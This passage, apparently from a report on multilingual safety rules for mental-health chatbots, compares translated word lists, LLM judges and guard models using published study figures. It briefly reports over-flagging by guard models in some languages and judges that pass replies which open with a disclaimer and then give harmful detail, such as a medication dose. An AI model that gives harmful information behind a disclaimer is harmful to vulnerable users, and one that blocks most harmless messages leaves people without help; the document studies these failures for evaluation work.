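Sceptics say that banning a word achieves little because its replacement soon acquires the same associations. Even Sugihara and Takei, who favour renaming, concede that its benefit may be temporary for this reason. Many English-speaking doctors, for example, switched from "noncompliant" to "nonadherent" because the older word suggested disobedience, and now both words are on all four lists that Zhou and colleagues compared.

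South Korean news coverage offers some support for the sceptics. In *Data-mining analysis of media frame effects on social perception of schizophrenia renaming*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023) collected nearly 9,000 articles from the country's largest news portal. A program sorted the articles into topics, and the researchers classified each topic as crime, medicine, policy or something else.

| Name in the article | Years | Share about crime |
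|---|---|---|
| Old | 2005–2010 | 11.5% |
| Old | 2012–2018 | 59.7% |
| New | 2012–2018 | 52.5% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the increase to several violent crimes that made the news, including a 2016 killing near Gangnam station in Seoul. So the renaming probably didn't cause the increase, but it did little to keep the new name from being associated with crime. Within seven years, journalists were writing about crime almost as often under the new name as under the old one.

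Koike reports that parents in Japan who could correctly identify the old and new names held more negative stereotypes about the new one than parents who could not. Perhaps people who know that both names refer to the same illness transfer their associations from the old name to the new one. The result only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.049), so it may be due to chance.

Stigma can also grow when people have no diagnostic label to react to. *Dignity in mental health care* describes four surveys in western Germany between 1990 and 2020, in which people read about someone with the symptoms of schizophrenia but did not see a diagnosis. Over those 30 years, respondents became less willing to accept the person in six of seven situations, such as renting them a room.

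This evidence supports the claim that stigma can carry over to an illness's new name, but not the sceptics' stronger claim that it always carries over completely. If it did, the students in Tokyo would have reacted to both names alike. With the new name, patients in Japan gained a better reputation, and more of them found out what illness they had.

Banning a word in a chatbot is a smaller measure than a national renaming, which came with training, publicity and a new account of the illness. According to the 2024 review, changing a word without changing the idea behind it may reduce stigma only temporarily. But a chatbot talks to one person at a time, and avoiding a word that person finds humiliating is worthwhile whatever the public later thinks of the replacement. Developers should expect to revise the list and should record when and why they added each word.

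### Putting the person first

Many English style guides recommend person-first wording, which names the person before the condition ("a person with schizophrenia" rather than "a schizophrenic"). This wording is meant to avoid defining people by an illness. A matcher can enforce part of this by banning nouns such as "schizophrenics". The singular is harder to ban because "a schizophrenic" also occurs in phrases like "a schizophrenic episode", where "schizophrenic" is an adjective describing the episode.

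Other languages distinguish labels from descriptions in different ways, if at all. Spanish omits the article before a noun that says what someone is, so *es esquizofrénico* can mean either "he is schizophrenic" or "he is a schizophrenic", and a developer cannot ban only the second meaning. Spanish also distinguishes *está deprimido*, which means that a man is depressed at the moment, from *es depresivo*, which makes depression part of his character. English lacks this contrast, so a translator working from an English list has no reason to ban *es depresivo*.

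German capitalizes the noun but not the adjective. *Die Depressive* is "the depressed woman", and *die depressive Phase* is "the depressive phase". If a rule targets the noun, a matcher that ignores capitalization, as most do, will also flag a harmless remark about a depressive phase.

In Japanese, a description always comes before the noun. "A person with schizophrenia" is *tōgō-shitchō-shō no hito*, with the illness first, so a rule about putting the person first makes no sense. A developer can still prefer this phrase to *tōgō-shitchō-shō kanja* ("schizophrenia patient"), but that is a rule against calling people patients, and Japanese speakers would have to say whether they want it.

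Some people reject person-first wording even in English. Many autistic adults prefer "autistic person" because they regard autism as part of who they are, and "person with autism" can sound to them like a call to get rid of it. In the Netherlands, more autistic adults seem to prefer the Dutch for "person with autism" than the Dutch for "autistic person", so a developer can't assume that people with the same diagnosis prefer the same wording in every language. Members of Alcoholics Anonymous traditionally introduce themselves with "I'm an alcoholic", and many of them consider the admission part of recovery.

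Person-first wording is a sensible default where the grammar allows it, unless the user's own words suggest another preference. A chatbot rarely needs to label the user, because it can say "you".

### Written criteria instead of a list

A reply can be stigmatizing without containing any listed word. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026) at the online therapy company BetterHelp asked language models to say how willing they would be to accept various fictional people and to write out their reasoning. One model accepted a depressed woman as a relative by marriage because her illness "is treatable", which implies that it might have turned down someone with a chronic illness. Another wrote that a man who hears voices poses "potential risks during social interaction". Neither remark contains an insult or a label, so a filter based on banned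 words would probably allow both.

A developer could instead give a model written criteria for stigma. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (Baes, Kang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much those criteria matter, using a benchmark of 470 English texts, made up of 249 passages from American news and 221 Reddit posts. Each text mentions ADHD, alcoholism, autism, borderline personality disorder, depression or schizophrenia. Two psychology professors and two doctoral students judged 87 of the texts stigmatizing, settling their disagreements by discussion. The team had searched for stigmatizing and difficult cases, so this share doesn't show how common stigma is online.

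Before discussion, the annotators agreed on 66% of the texts, which is moderate at best for experts with a codebook. They added explicit rules in the third round. A text counts as stigmatizing if it attributes a bad trait to people because of a mental health condition, or if it expresses fear or disgust towards them, treats them badly or demeans them for that reason. It doesn't count if its criticism has nothing to do with the condition or if it only comments on stigma.

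The researchers then asked four models whether each text contained stigma. The published rates correspond to these numbers of errors on the 383 harmless and 87 stigmatizing texts.

| Model | Question alone: false alarms / misses | With a definition and examples | With the rules as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 127 / 30 | 86 / 40 | 47 / 56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82 / 57 | 131 / 38 | 94 / 44 |
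| Gemini 3 Flash | 102 / 23 | 127 / 25 | 87 / 39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 192 / 12 | 140 / 18 | 135 / 22 |

When given only the question, every model flagged more texts than the experts did, and GPT-5.5 flagged half of the harmless ones. Adding the rules to the definition and examples reduced false alarms but increased misses for all four models, though GPT-5.5's false alarms hardly fell. Claude, which improved most in overall accuracy, missed 56 of the 87 stigmatizing texts. DeepSeek still raised more false alarms with the full prompt than with the question alone. The rules therefore made the models less likely to label a text stigmatizing, but only partly better at recognizing stigma.

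The models made errors like those of a word matcher. They flagged a question about whether cannabis can lead to schizophrenia, which is negative but blames nobody. They tended to miss subtler remarks, such as one that dismissed ADHD as "an excuse". Baes and colleagues also found no reliable link between the experts' labels and the output of existing programs for detecting negative sentiment, hate speech or toxicity.

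Training a model on other English data about stigma didn't solve the problem either. The team trained a small model on interviews in which people told a chatbot what they thought of a fictional character with depression. The model classified 92% of the interview passages correctly, but only 31% of the new texts. If a detector can fail this badly on a different kind of English, a developer has no reason to trust it in Korean without testing it. The benchmark can't be used for that test, and its makers acknowledge that people may express stigma differently in other languages.

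### Quoted words and self-descriptions

Of the 87 stigmatizing texts, 24 contained self-stigma, meaning the writers applied the stereotype to themselves. The codebook counts this as both expressing stigma and experiencing it. It also counts accounts of stigma from others, such as a landlord who turned the writer down because of an illness. This makes sense for research on public language, but a chatbot that blocked such messages would silence the people the rule is meant to protect. As with "commit suicide", the ban should apply only to the chatbot's replies. If a user writes "I'm just a junkie", the chatbot can respond to the shame without repeating the word.

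Some replies need a banned word. Kako (賀古) gives interim results in *2009 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* for about 200 schizophrenia patients at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan. Seven years after the renaming, 4.7% of them still knew their illness by the old name. If one of them asks a chatbot what *seishin-bunretsu-byō* is, the most useful answer is that it is the former name of *tōgō-shitchō-shō*. A ban on the old name would block this reply. The patient might then search for the old name and find only outdated pages that describe the illness as progressive.

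Names of organizations cause the same problem. A list that bans "alcoholic" will block a referral to Alcoholics Anonymous if the matcher accepts substrings, and a German list that bans *Alkoholiker* will block *Anonyme Alkoholiker*. The developer can exempt these names with a list of harmless phrases, like the one for exaggerations about dying, but needs each group's local name.

Quotations are harder to exempt. Suppose a user wants help writing a complaint to her employer about a colleague who called her a psycho. The complaint is stronger if it quotes the colleague's exact word. A developer could allow banned words inside quotation marks, but the matcher would have to recognize the marks used in each language, such as English ("psycho"), French (« psycho ») and Japanese (「サイコ」). People often leave the marks out in casual writing, and a model may too.

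The exception should cover replies that report a stigmatizing word but not replies that adopt it. Allowing any word the user has already written would be simpler, but it would let the chatbot call a user's ex-wife a psycho if he had done so first. A word matcher can't distinguish reporting a word from adopting it in any language. Where the exact word isn't needed, the chatbot can avoid the problem by writing "It must have hurt when he called you that."

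## Using models in place of translated word lists

A developer without a good list of crisis phrases in a language can use a model to assess the conversation instead. The model can work on an English translation or apply the rule directly to the original Arabic or Korean. In principle, either method can detect danger in a sentence that nobody thought to list, such as the Korean post about hoping one's eyes don't open. In tests so far, however, models have done much better in some languages than in others.

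### Checking the conversation in English

*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on calls to Lebanon's national suicide helpline. Software at the helpline transcribed the calls and removed names, so the recordings never left the service. During each call, the operator recorded whether the caller wished to be dead, had thought of a method, intended to act or had a plan. The researchers counted a call as high-risk if it included a method, an intention or a plan, and as at-risk if it included a wish to be dead or general thoughts of suicide, so a call could be both.

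A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, then translated the transcripts into English. The researchers trained several models on most of the calls in each language and tested them on the rest. The table shows the main model for each language.

| | Arabic transcripts | English translations |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk calls found | 12 of 18 (66.7%) | 16 of 18 (88.9%) |
| False alarms in the high-risk test | 3 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
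| At-risk calls found | 29 of 39 | 30 of 39 |
| False alarms in the at-risk test | 10 of 36 | 9 of 36 |

The seemingly large gap on high-risk calls amounts to four calls. The true rate could plausibly be from 44% to 84% for the Arabic model and from 67% to 97% for the English one. The results also come from different types of model, an Arabic-specialized model for Arabic and a general-purpose Llama model for English.

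Four of the five LLMs found more high-risk calls in English than in Arabic. The Llama model, for example, found 16 in English and 10 in Arabic. The fifth, the large Arabic-specialist model, found 12 in both. These within-model comparisons support translation better than the headline figures do, although all five models were tested on the same 18 calls.

Part of the gap may come from the cut-off score each model uses to label a call high-risk. When a high-risk call and another call are picked at random, the main Arabic model scores the high-risk call higher 90.6% of the time, compared with 92.6% for the main English model. The Arabic model therefore ranks calls almost as well, and a lower cut-off might find more callers in danger, but with more false alarms, possibly many more. AraBERT, a smaller Arabic model, found 15 of the 18 high-risk calls, but its published scores imply 16 false alarms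 among the other 42.

Before the comparison, the researchers dropped 29 calls with malformed or incomplete English translations from both the Arabic and English sets. This keeps the comparison fair, but a live service can't exclude callers. Failed translations removed 20 of the 317 otherwise usable calls for the high-risk task. If such calls were not assessed for risk, and high-risk callers were as likely as others to be among them, the English model's rate would fall from 89% to about 83%. A developer could avoid much of this loss by checking that each translation is complete and sending calls with failed translations to an Arabic model.

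A chatbot would also give the models less text. The median Arabic transcript had 732 words, so one mistranslated phrase may not matter much, but a chatbot may have to react to a single sentence. Many developers also lack training examples. Before training on helpline calls, the English model found 11 of the 18 high-risk calls and the Arabic model found none. Both are older models, and current ones would probably do better without that training.

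### Evidence against translating first

Other studies have found that translation makes the task harder. Lee and colleagues' classifier, for example, became less accurate when the researchers translated Korean forum posts. Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, tested how well seven language models detected depression or suicidal thoughts in eight datasets of online posts in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. The models generally did worse after machine translation.

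But Raihan and colleagues translated each post into English and then back into its original language. The models therefore read twice-translated Arabic or Thai rather than English, which they handle better. The study shows that machine translation damages these texts, but it doesn't test checking them in English.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. Raihan and colleagues write that performance fell more in Spanish and Arabic than in Portuguese, Russian and Bengali, but their published scores don't show this. The scores run from 0 to 1, and both misses and false alarms lower them. When the models reasoned step by step, GPT-4o's score fell by exactly 0.07 on all eight datasets, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by exactly 0.06. Separate tests in six languages would rarely produce identical losses, so until someone explains the pattern, the scores are poor evidence about which languages translate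 badly.

The direction of translation matters too. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested four open systems on COVID-19 texts in 30 languages. They consider a score below 20 a sign of substantial information loss and translations scoring above 35 generally understandable. The best system averaged 41 when translating into English and 32 when translating out of it. For Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, the best scores were 33 into English and 17 out of it.

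A developer who translates conversations into English to check them can therefore use the better direction. A developer who also writes the chatbot's replies in English and translates them for the user depends on the worse direction too, and has to check the translated replies as well. These scores measure how closely a translation's wording matches a human one, not whether it keeps a user's desperation. Ticona and Anastasopoulos warn that a small shift in urgency during translation can affect a model's next decision.

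On balance, the helpline study is the best evidence for checking in English, because it used real callers and tested the same models on both versions. It supports trying this method with Levantine Arabic and a strong translator. It provides little evidence about Tigrinya, and none about running an English word list on translated text, because the researchers used models to judge the translations. A word list would depend much more on whether the translator chose a listed word.

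### Letting a model read the original

A multilingual model avoids the translation step. Raihan and colleagues' untranslated posts include four datasets on suicidal thoughts. The table compares the scores the models got using step-by-step reasoning with the best result from the earlier paper on each dataset.

| Language of the posts | Best earlier result | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ministral 8B |
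|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| Portuguese | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Arabic | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Spanish | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

The rows can't be compared because their posts and labels differ, and there is no English row. In every row, the two large models, without any training on the posts, did about as well as the earlier systems, while the small model did badly. Only the Portuguese set is known to have expert labels, and the odd pattern in the translated scores is a reason for some caution about these scores too.

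In *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, Xu and Abdullah (2026) used language models to simulate therapy sessions with 12 fictional patients in English as well as Mandarin, Hindi and Bengali. Each patient had a known level of depression, and only the patient's nationality and language changed between versions. Five models then compared the sessions of two patients at a time and picked the more depressed one. One of the five, GPT-4o mini, had also played the therapist in the sessions. There were 66 pairs per language, and guessing would be right about half the time.

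| Judge | English | Mandarin | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 95% | 86% | 88% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 85% | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89% | 80% | 73% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 98% | 85% | 67% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 76% | 65% | 45% |

Every judge did best in English. Xu and Abdullah point out that this could be because the judges read other languages less well, or because the models that wrote the sessions portrayed depression less clearly in those languages. No clinicians or native speakers checked the sessions.

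The table helps distinguish between these explanations for Bengali. The two larger judges were right about more than 90% of the Bengali pairs, so the sessions must have contained enough clues. The three small judges read the same sessions and did far worse, which suggests that their main problem was reading Bengali. For Mandarin and Hindi, where the larger judges were also less accurate, either explanation could hold.

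These percentages leave out pairs that a judge called a tie, which raises DeepSeek-R1-8B's score in English. The published figures imply that it called ties in 10 of the 66 English pairs but only one of the Mandarin pairs. If ties count as failures, it judged 55 pairs correctly in each language, and its apparent advantage in English disappears. It judged only 39 pairs correctly in Hindi and 38 in Bengali.

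Its mistakes in Bengali were also more serious, because most of them mixed up patients in different categories of severity, whereas its single English mistake involved two patients in the same category. All three small judges have 8 billion parameters, so a charity could run them on its own computer and no conversation would leave the organization. The models that best protect privacy may therefore work worst for Bengali speakers.

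A model can also rate the same text differently in different languages. Ticona and Anastasopoulos translated 100 descriptions of natural disasters and other hazards into 29 languages and asked a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, how urgent each was. The model rated a major gas leak as critical in English and Indonesian, high in Spanish, medium in Chinese, low in Marathi and not urgent in Amharic. Eight people who read the descriptions in English and in Spanish, Greek, Bengali or Hindi mostly gave similar ratings in both languages.

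This is a warning about cheap models more than about models in general. Llama 3.2 officially supports only eight languages, and even in English it gave a high rating to a request for help with trimming trees before strong winds. The researchers translated the instructions as well as the descriptions, so poorly translated instructions may explain some of the changes. A developer can avoid translating anything by keeping the instructions in English, as Lyu and colleagues did with the questions in their verification layer.

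### Guard models in many languages

Some guard models already cover dozens of languages, which makes them seem a natural replacement for word lists, but many are built to detect different things from a list of trigger words. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a guard from the company Astroware AI that classifies user messages by whether they ask for dangerous help. Insults score close to zero because they don't ask for anything. By that reasoning, "I want to die" would also score low, although it is the kind of message that should start the crisis procedure. A developer would have to retrain such a guard, or give it a new policy, before using it in place of a word list.

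The guard covers 46 languages, and its makers published errors by language group. The table shows the smaller of its two versions.

| Language group | Harmless messages flagged | Harmful messages missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| European languages, Turkish and Hebrew | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic, Persian and Urdu | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian languages | 62.7% | 8.7% |
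| Indic languages, such as Hindi and Tamil | 68.5% | 5.8% |

These rates combine self-harm with weapons, fraud and other topics, so the rate for self-harm alone could be quite different. They also depend on the test. The same guard flagged only 4.3% of harmless messages on seven standard English benchmarks. Still, a guard that blocks two in three harmless messages in Hindi or Tamil would make a chatbot almost useless in those languages, and the larger version did only slightly better.

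*HaloGuard 1.0* attributes these false alarms to limited training data and states that Indic and Southeast Asian languages have the smallest shares of harmful examples. But by its own figures, harmful examples make up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 25.4% of the data for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the guard did far better. The cause of the false alarms remains unclear.

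An early version of the team's guard flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe. The developers had translated only the harmful examples, so the guard had learned to treat Chinese characters as a sign of harm. They fixed this, at least partly, by translating harmless examples as well. Anyone who trains a crisis classifier on translated messages could make the same mistake by translating the crisis messages and leaving the ordinary ones in English.

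The team had also used a word search to find refusals by a translating model. The search relied on a list of English phrases, so it missed a refusal in Swahili, which entered the data as a harmless message. A model that compares meanings detected refusals better. But when the team asked a model to check whether Amharic translations kept their intent, it rejected 29 of 30 that proved accurate in further checks, including a manual review. The team switched off that check for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. A developer who can't read Amharic may have no automatic way to tell whether a translated rule is any good.

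*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that a newer guard from the same series, which checks the chatbot's replies, misses 22.2% of harmful replies in Hindi and 4.6% in English. The first guard's errors in Hindi, by contrast, were mostly false alarms. The tests differ, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable, but a developer can't assume that a model weak in a language will raise false alarms rather than miss harmful content.

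A good score on one multilingual test doesn't guarantee a good score on another. *SingGuard* (2026) compares guards on PolyGuardPrompts, a set of requests and replies in 17 languages, and RTP-LX, a set of toxic texts. Many guards scored 15 to 35 points lower on RTP-LX. One version of Qwen3Guard, whose developers say it covers 119 languages, fell from 84 to 52. *SingGuard* describes RTP-LX as the harder test, but it is also a different task, since it includes insults and hate speech that contain no request. HaloGuard's developers left it out for that reason. The drop may therefore have more to do with what these guards are designed to detect than with how well they handle Thai or Arabic.

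### Why safety varies between languages

Bad translation accounts for little of the variation in how chat models respond to harmful requests in different languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, put 315 such requests, each in ten languages, to commercial chat models from five companies. They tested 61 configurations, many of which were the same model with a different setting for randomness. They used a statistical method from educational testing to separate out how safe each model is overall, how hard each request is and how hard each language is. Translation quality explained about 1% of what remained, which was the extra difficulty of a particular request in a particular language.

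A few mistranslations had a large effect, however. One turned a request about how to hot-wire a car into a request about how to warm it. Zhang and colleagues also asked native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali about 30 requests that were perfectly translated but had extreme results. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution or wording that sounded less threatening in the speakers' culture. Those 12 are too few to show how common such mismatches are, but they resemble the failures of conceptual equivalence that clinical researchers find in questionnaires.

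In 22 of the 61 configurations, including every configuration of Grok and DeepSeek, the model gave harmful answers most often in English. The researchers found that failure to understand the requests explained very little of why Grok seemed safer in other languages. The study measured whether chat models refuse requests, not whether they can apply a safety rule to someone else's text. Still, a model's English results are not necessarily the best it can do.

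Nine governments and international bodies tested models in the second role. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, describe how participants including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the European Union put prompts in ten languages to two older open models. A third model judged the replies, and human annotators then judged them too. The LLM judge and the humans disagreed about this share of replies:

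| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| English, Cantonese, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |

The order doesn't follow the amount of text available in each language, since Japanese has far more than Kiswahili. Outside English, attempts to get around the safeguards caused the most disagreement, but the Cantonese test didn't include any. Most languages had only a few annotators, who sometimes changed their minds on a second reading, so some of the differences may come from the annotators rather than the judge. The five categories tested did not include self-harm.

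The most common cause of disagreement was that a reply opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, and the judge accepted it because of the warning. A mental health chatbot might similarly write "I can't advise you on doses, but most people start with 50 mg of sertraline." An LLM judge that made the same mistake would let this reply through, but a matcher that looks for a medicine's name near a number and "mg" would catch it, because the disclaimer doesn't affect the match.

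Models are better than translated word lists at recognizing polite refusals. Vij and colleagues found that replies in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct "no". Some Cantonese refusals described a legal alternative in detail or advised the user against the idea. A developer therefore can't rely on a translated list of phrases such as "I can't help with that" to tell whether a chatbot has refused to give a diet plan.

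### Is the harm in the behaviour or in the words?

Sabadin and colleagues argue that developers should look for harmful behaviour instead of harmful words. They point out that people ask children to keep secrets, cut others off from their friends and demand money in every language, but the words they use vary and are often innocent. Much of what adults say when grooming children is praise, small talk and questions about the child's day. A system that recognizes these acts should therefore work well in every language it serves, and its performance should vary less between languages than that of a system that recognizes words.

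A word list can't determine whether "don't tell your mum about our chats" is harmful, because the same words can be sent for different reasons. The message is an attempt to isolate the child when an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old, but it is harmless from an older sibling who is planning a surprise present.

The study tests only half of this argument, that existing systems judge by form. The researchers gave five open systems, ranging from the lexicon of offensive words to two multilingual guard models, hateful sentences and harmless ones that looked similar. They measured how well each system ranked the hateful sentences above the harmless ones and compared this with the accuracy of a single native speaker. The systems did worse than the native speaker in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine of the eleven languages, but stayed close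 to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. The gap between the best- and worst-served languages therefore grew as the systems improved.

These results fit the argument, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the guard models understand little Arabic and would fail on Arabic sentences whether they looked for words or for acts. Deciding between these explanations would require a system that recognizes acts and a test of whether it works equally well everywhere. Sabadin and colleagues say that no such test sets exist yet for grooming, coercion or scams.

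The first HaloGuard model comes close to such a system. Its developers wanted it to learn intentions instead of words, so they paired each type of harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject and with similar vocabulary, so that only the intention differed. They translated the pairs into 46 languages. The model still flagged 68.5% of harmless messages in Indic languages and 22.1% in English. Training a model to look for intentions evidently doesn't make it equally good at finding them in every language. It is a small model, though, and Sabadin and colleagues predict smaller differences only among systems that can already tell harmful messages from harmless ones well.

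For mental health chatbots, the argument holds for only some rules. A chatbot can give a dose or claim to be a therapist without using any listed term. Rules about these acts would probably work better across languages and dialects if developers described the act and had a capable model check for it.

A system that checks only what a reply does would miss harm caused by its wording. It would pass a correct diagnosis that uses the old Japanese name for schizophrenia, or a sympathetic answer that calls suicide *Freitod* in German. It would also pass a reply that refers someone to a helpline but gives a wrong, and therefore useless, number. Even when the system recognizes what a reply does, it still has to judge whether that suits the setting, since suggesting that a relative come to an appointment may be good advice in rural Karnataka and intrusive elsewhere.

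Chatbot developers also have an advantage over the social media platforms that Sabadin and colleagues have in mind, because they know who is speaking. If a chatbot writes "don't tell your mum about our chats" to a teenager, the developer knows the sender isn't an innocent sibling, so a banned phrase is enough to catch that particular sentence. Word lists therefore work better on a chatbot's replies than on messages between strangers, provided they are written in the right language.

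### Losing a verdict that anyone can recompute

A model that replaces a word list gives a label, perhaps with a category and a confidence score, but no matched entry to explain the label. It can also write an explanation, but this may not be the actual reason for the label. In Lyu and colleagues' study, for example, the LLM judge flagged replies for lacking a crisis number, even though the same model had found the number when asked about it separately.

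Checking the same message twice can also give different answers. Zhang and colleagues sent each request ten times and found that the models' answers varied more in languages with little training text, such as Javanese and Swahili, than in English. If guard models behave the same way, a Swahili speaker who sends the same message twice is more likely than an English speaker to be offered a helpline only once.

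An open model that the developer stores and runs with randomness switched off will normally give the same verdict on the same input, whereas a company can update a model behind an API without telling anyone. If the model reads a translation, the developer has to save the translation too. An auditor can then reproduce a verdict, but these records don't show why the model reached it.

A model is also harder to correct than a word list. If a helpline worker in Mexico reports that the chatbot ignored *petatearse*, someone can add the word to a list and search old messages to see exactly what will change. With a model, the developer has to reword the instructions or retrain it, and either can change how it classifies unrelated messages. Lyu and colleagues' rewording had this effect in English, and such side effects would be harder to notice in a language that nobody on the team reads.

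A transparent word list can still consistently miss most people in danger. For trigger words, a developer can use both a list and a model, and have the program start the crisis procedure if either one flags a message. Suppose the list catches 40% of crisis messages and the model catches 80%. If their misses are unrelated, together they catch 88%, because only 12% get past both. In practice the misses will overlap, since a model that handles Amharic poorly and a list translated without consulting Amharic speakers are likely to overlook the same idioms. False alarms also add up, so this approach suits showing a helpline banner better than alerting a human reviewer.

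## Testing whether a translated rule still does the same job

Developers can find out how many people in danger a system misses only by testing it, whether it uses a translated list, a model or both. They run it on cases whose right answers are already known and count the misses and false alarms in each language. The result depends heavily on who wrote the cases and who supplied the answers.

### Translated, rewritten and native cases

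A developer can translate English test cases, rewrite them to suit the new culture, or collect cases from native speakers. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a general safety test with 45,000 entries in 12 languages, uses all three kinds. Each kind of case tests something different, as the example of a Spanish test shows.

| Kind of case | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Translated | An American's message about failing the SAT, in Spanish | Does the rule give the same verdict on the same content? |
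| Rewritten | The same message, but about the *selectividad*, Spain's university entrance exam | Does the rule still work when the details are local? |
| Native | A message that a student in Spain wrote | Does the rule work on what people type? |

Translated cases are useful because each one has an English original. If the English rule flags a message and the Spanish rule doesn't flag its translation, the developer can compare the two and find out why. This is an easy way to catch mechanical faults, such as a matcher that mishandles Turkish capitals.

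A test made only of translations, however, makes a translated rule look better than it is, because the word list and the test share the same mistakes. If a machine translates "suicide note" as the unnatural German word *Selbstmordbrief* in both, the rule catches the test message, and nobody notices that the usual word, *Abschiedsbrief*, is missing from the list. The false alarm rate also looks too low, because the harmless messages were translated from English and none contains a Spanish idiom like *me muero de risa* ("I'm dying of laughter"), which the rule might wrongly flag.

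An accurately translated test can still miss harms that matter in another culture. For *All Languages Matter* (2023), professional translators proofread machine-translated safety prompts twice, and more than 99% of an inspected sample passed, but the paper warns that the translations may not represent harm in the other cultures. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) points out that a translated test inherits its categories of harm from English, and it defines 25 kinds of harm separately for each country. A crisis test translated from American messages might include students with college debt but omit forced marriage, which the Pakistani panels considered a warning sign. *BabelSafe* (2026) is a useful model for rules that come from legislation because it derives its cases from 17 regional regulatory sources and treats Canadian French separately from French.

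Rewriting a case well is difficult. Ning and colleagues had a language model translate each English case, check whether the result suited the culture and kept the harmful intent, and revise it if necessary. People then corrected the translation. In a sample of Bengali cases, plain machine translation had an error rate of 71%, and the full process reduced it to 12%. For Malay, the rate fell from 36% to 3%. A Bengali test with 12% of its cases faulty still can't measure a miss rate of 5%.

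*MrGuard* (2025) has a three-point scale for checking such cases. A case gets 0 if its correct label has changed, 1 if the label is the same but the meaning has shifted, and 2 if both are intact. A 1 can be acceptable for a rewritten case, because the rewrite was meant to change the exam. A case that gets 0 needs to be relabeled or removed.

Native cases are the best evidence if the developer doesn't use the tool under test to find them. Someone who searches old conversations for the trigger words will find only messages that the list catches, so the miss rate will appear to be zero. *LinguaSafe* has a milder form of this problem. It used two guard models to select harmful posts from forums and social media, so posts that the models failed to recognize were probably left out. Developers can avoid this problem by sampling messages at random or by asking native speakers what someone in a given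 situation would type.

Native cases are much easier to get for rules about the chatbot's replies, because the developer can run the chatbot in the new language and collect what it writes.

### Who supplies the right answers

Local clinicians should label the cases, because they know what counts as an emergency where they work. People who have been suicidal should label them too, since they may know better what a phrase means in a crisis. Neither group should see the rule's results before labeling, and neither should include anyone who wrote the list.

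If two clinicians often disagree about which messages call for the crisis procedure, the rule has no clear standard to meet. The usual measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two clinicians label 200 messages like this:

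| | Clinician B: crisis | Clinician B: no crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician A: crisis | 40 | 20 |
| Clinician A: no crisis | 10 | 130 |

The two clinicians agreed on 170 of the 200 messages, so *p*ₒ is 0.85. Clinician A chose "crisis" for 30% of the messages and clinician B for 25%. By chance they would both choose it 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of the time and both reject it 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of the time, which makes *p*ₑ 0.60. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63.

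Kappa also depends on how common crises are in the test. If each clinician had chosen "crisis" for only 20 messages and they had agreed on five of those, they would still have agreed on 170 messages in all, but kappa would be 0.17. A developer who compares kappa between Korean and English should therefore use test sets with a similar share of crises.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much agreement raters can reach. It examines VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health), a test in which one language model plays a user who may be suicidal and another judges how the chatbot responds. Six clinicians rated 90 of these conversations on five aspects of safety, with three clinicians per conversation. Their agreement was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82) on Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles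 kappa but allows more than two raters.

The three clinicians agreed well for such a hard question, though they all gave the same rating in only 336 of 450 cases. When two of them differed, the most common combination was "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other. The clinicians had trained together and received feedback along the way, and all three worked for Spring Health, which developed the test, so clinicians from different hospitals would probably agree less.

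The language models acting as judges agreed with the clinicians' majority at 0.77 to 0.82, about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. But the judge with the highest agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.5, missed 24 of the 106 ratings of "high potential for harm", while GPT-5.2, at 0.78, missed 16. The differences between the judges may be due to chance. Still, a developer checking a judge in Thai needs to know how many such ratings it misses, as well as its overall agreement with clinicians.

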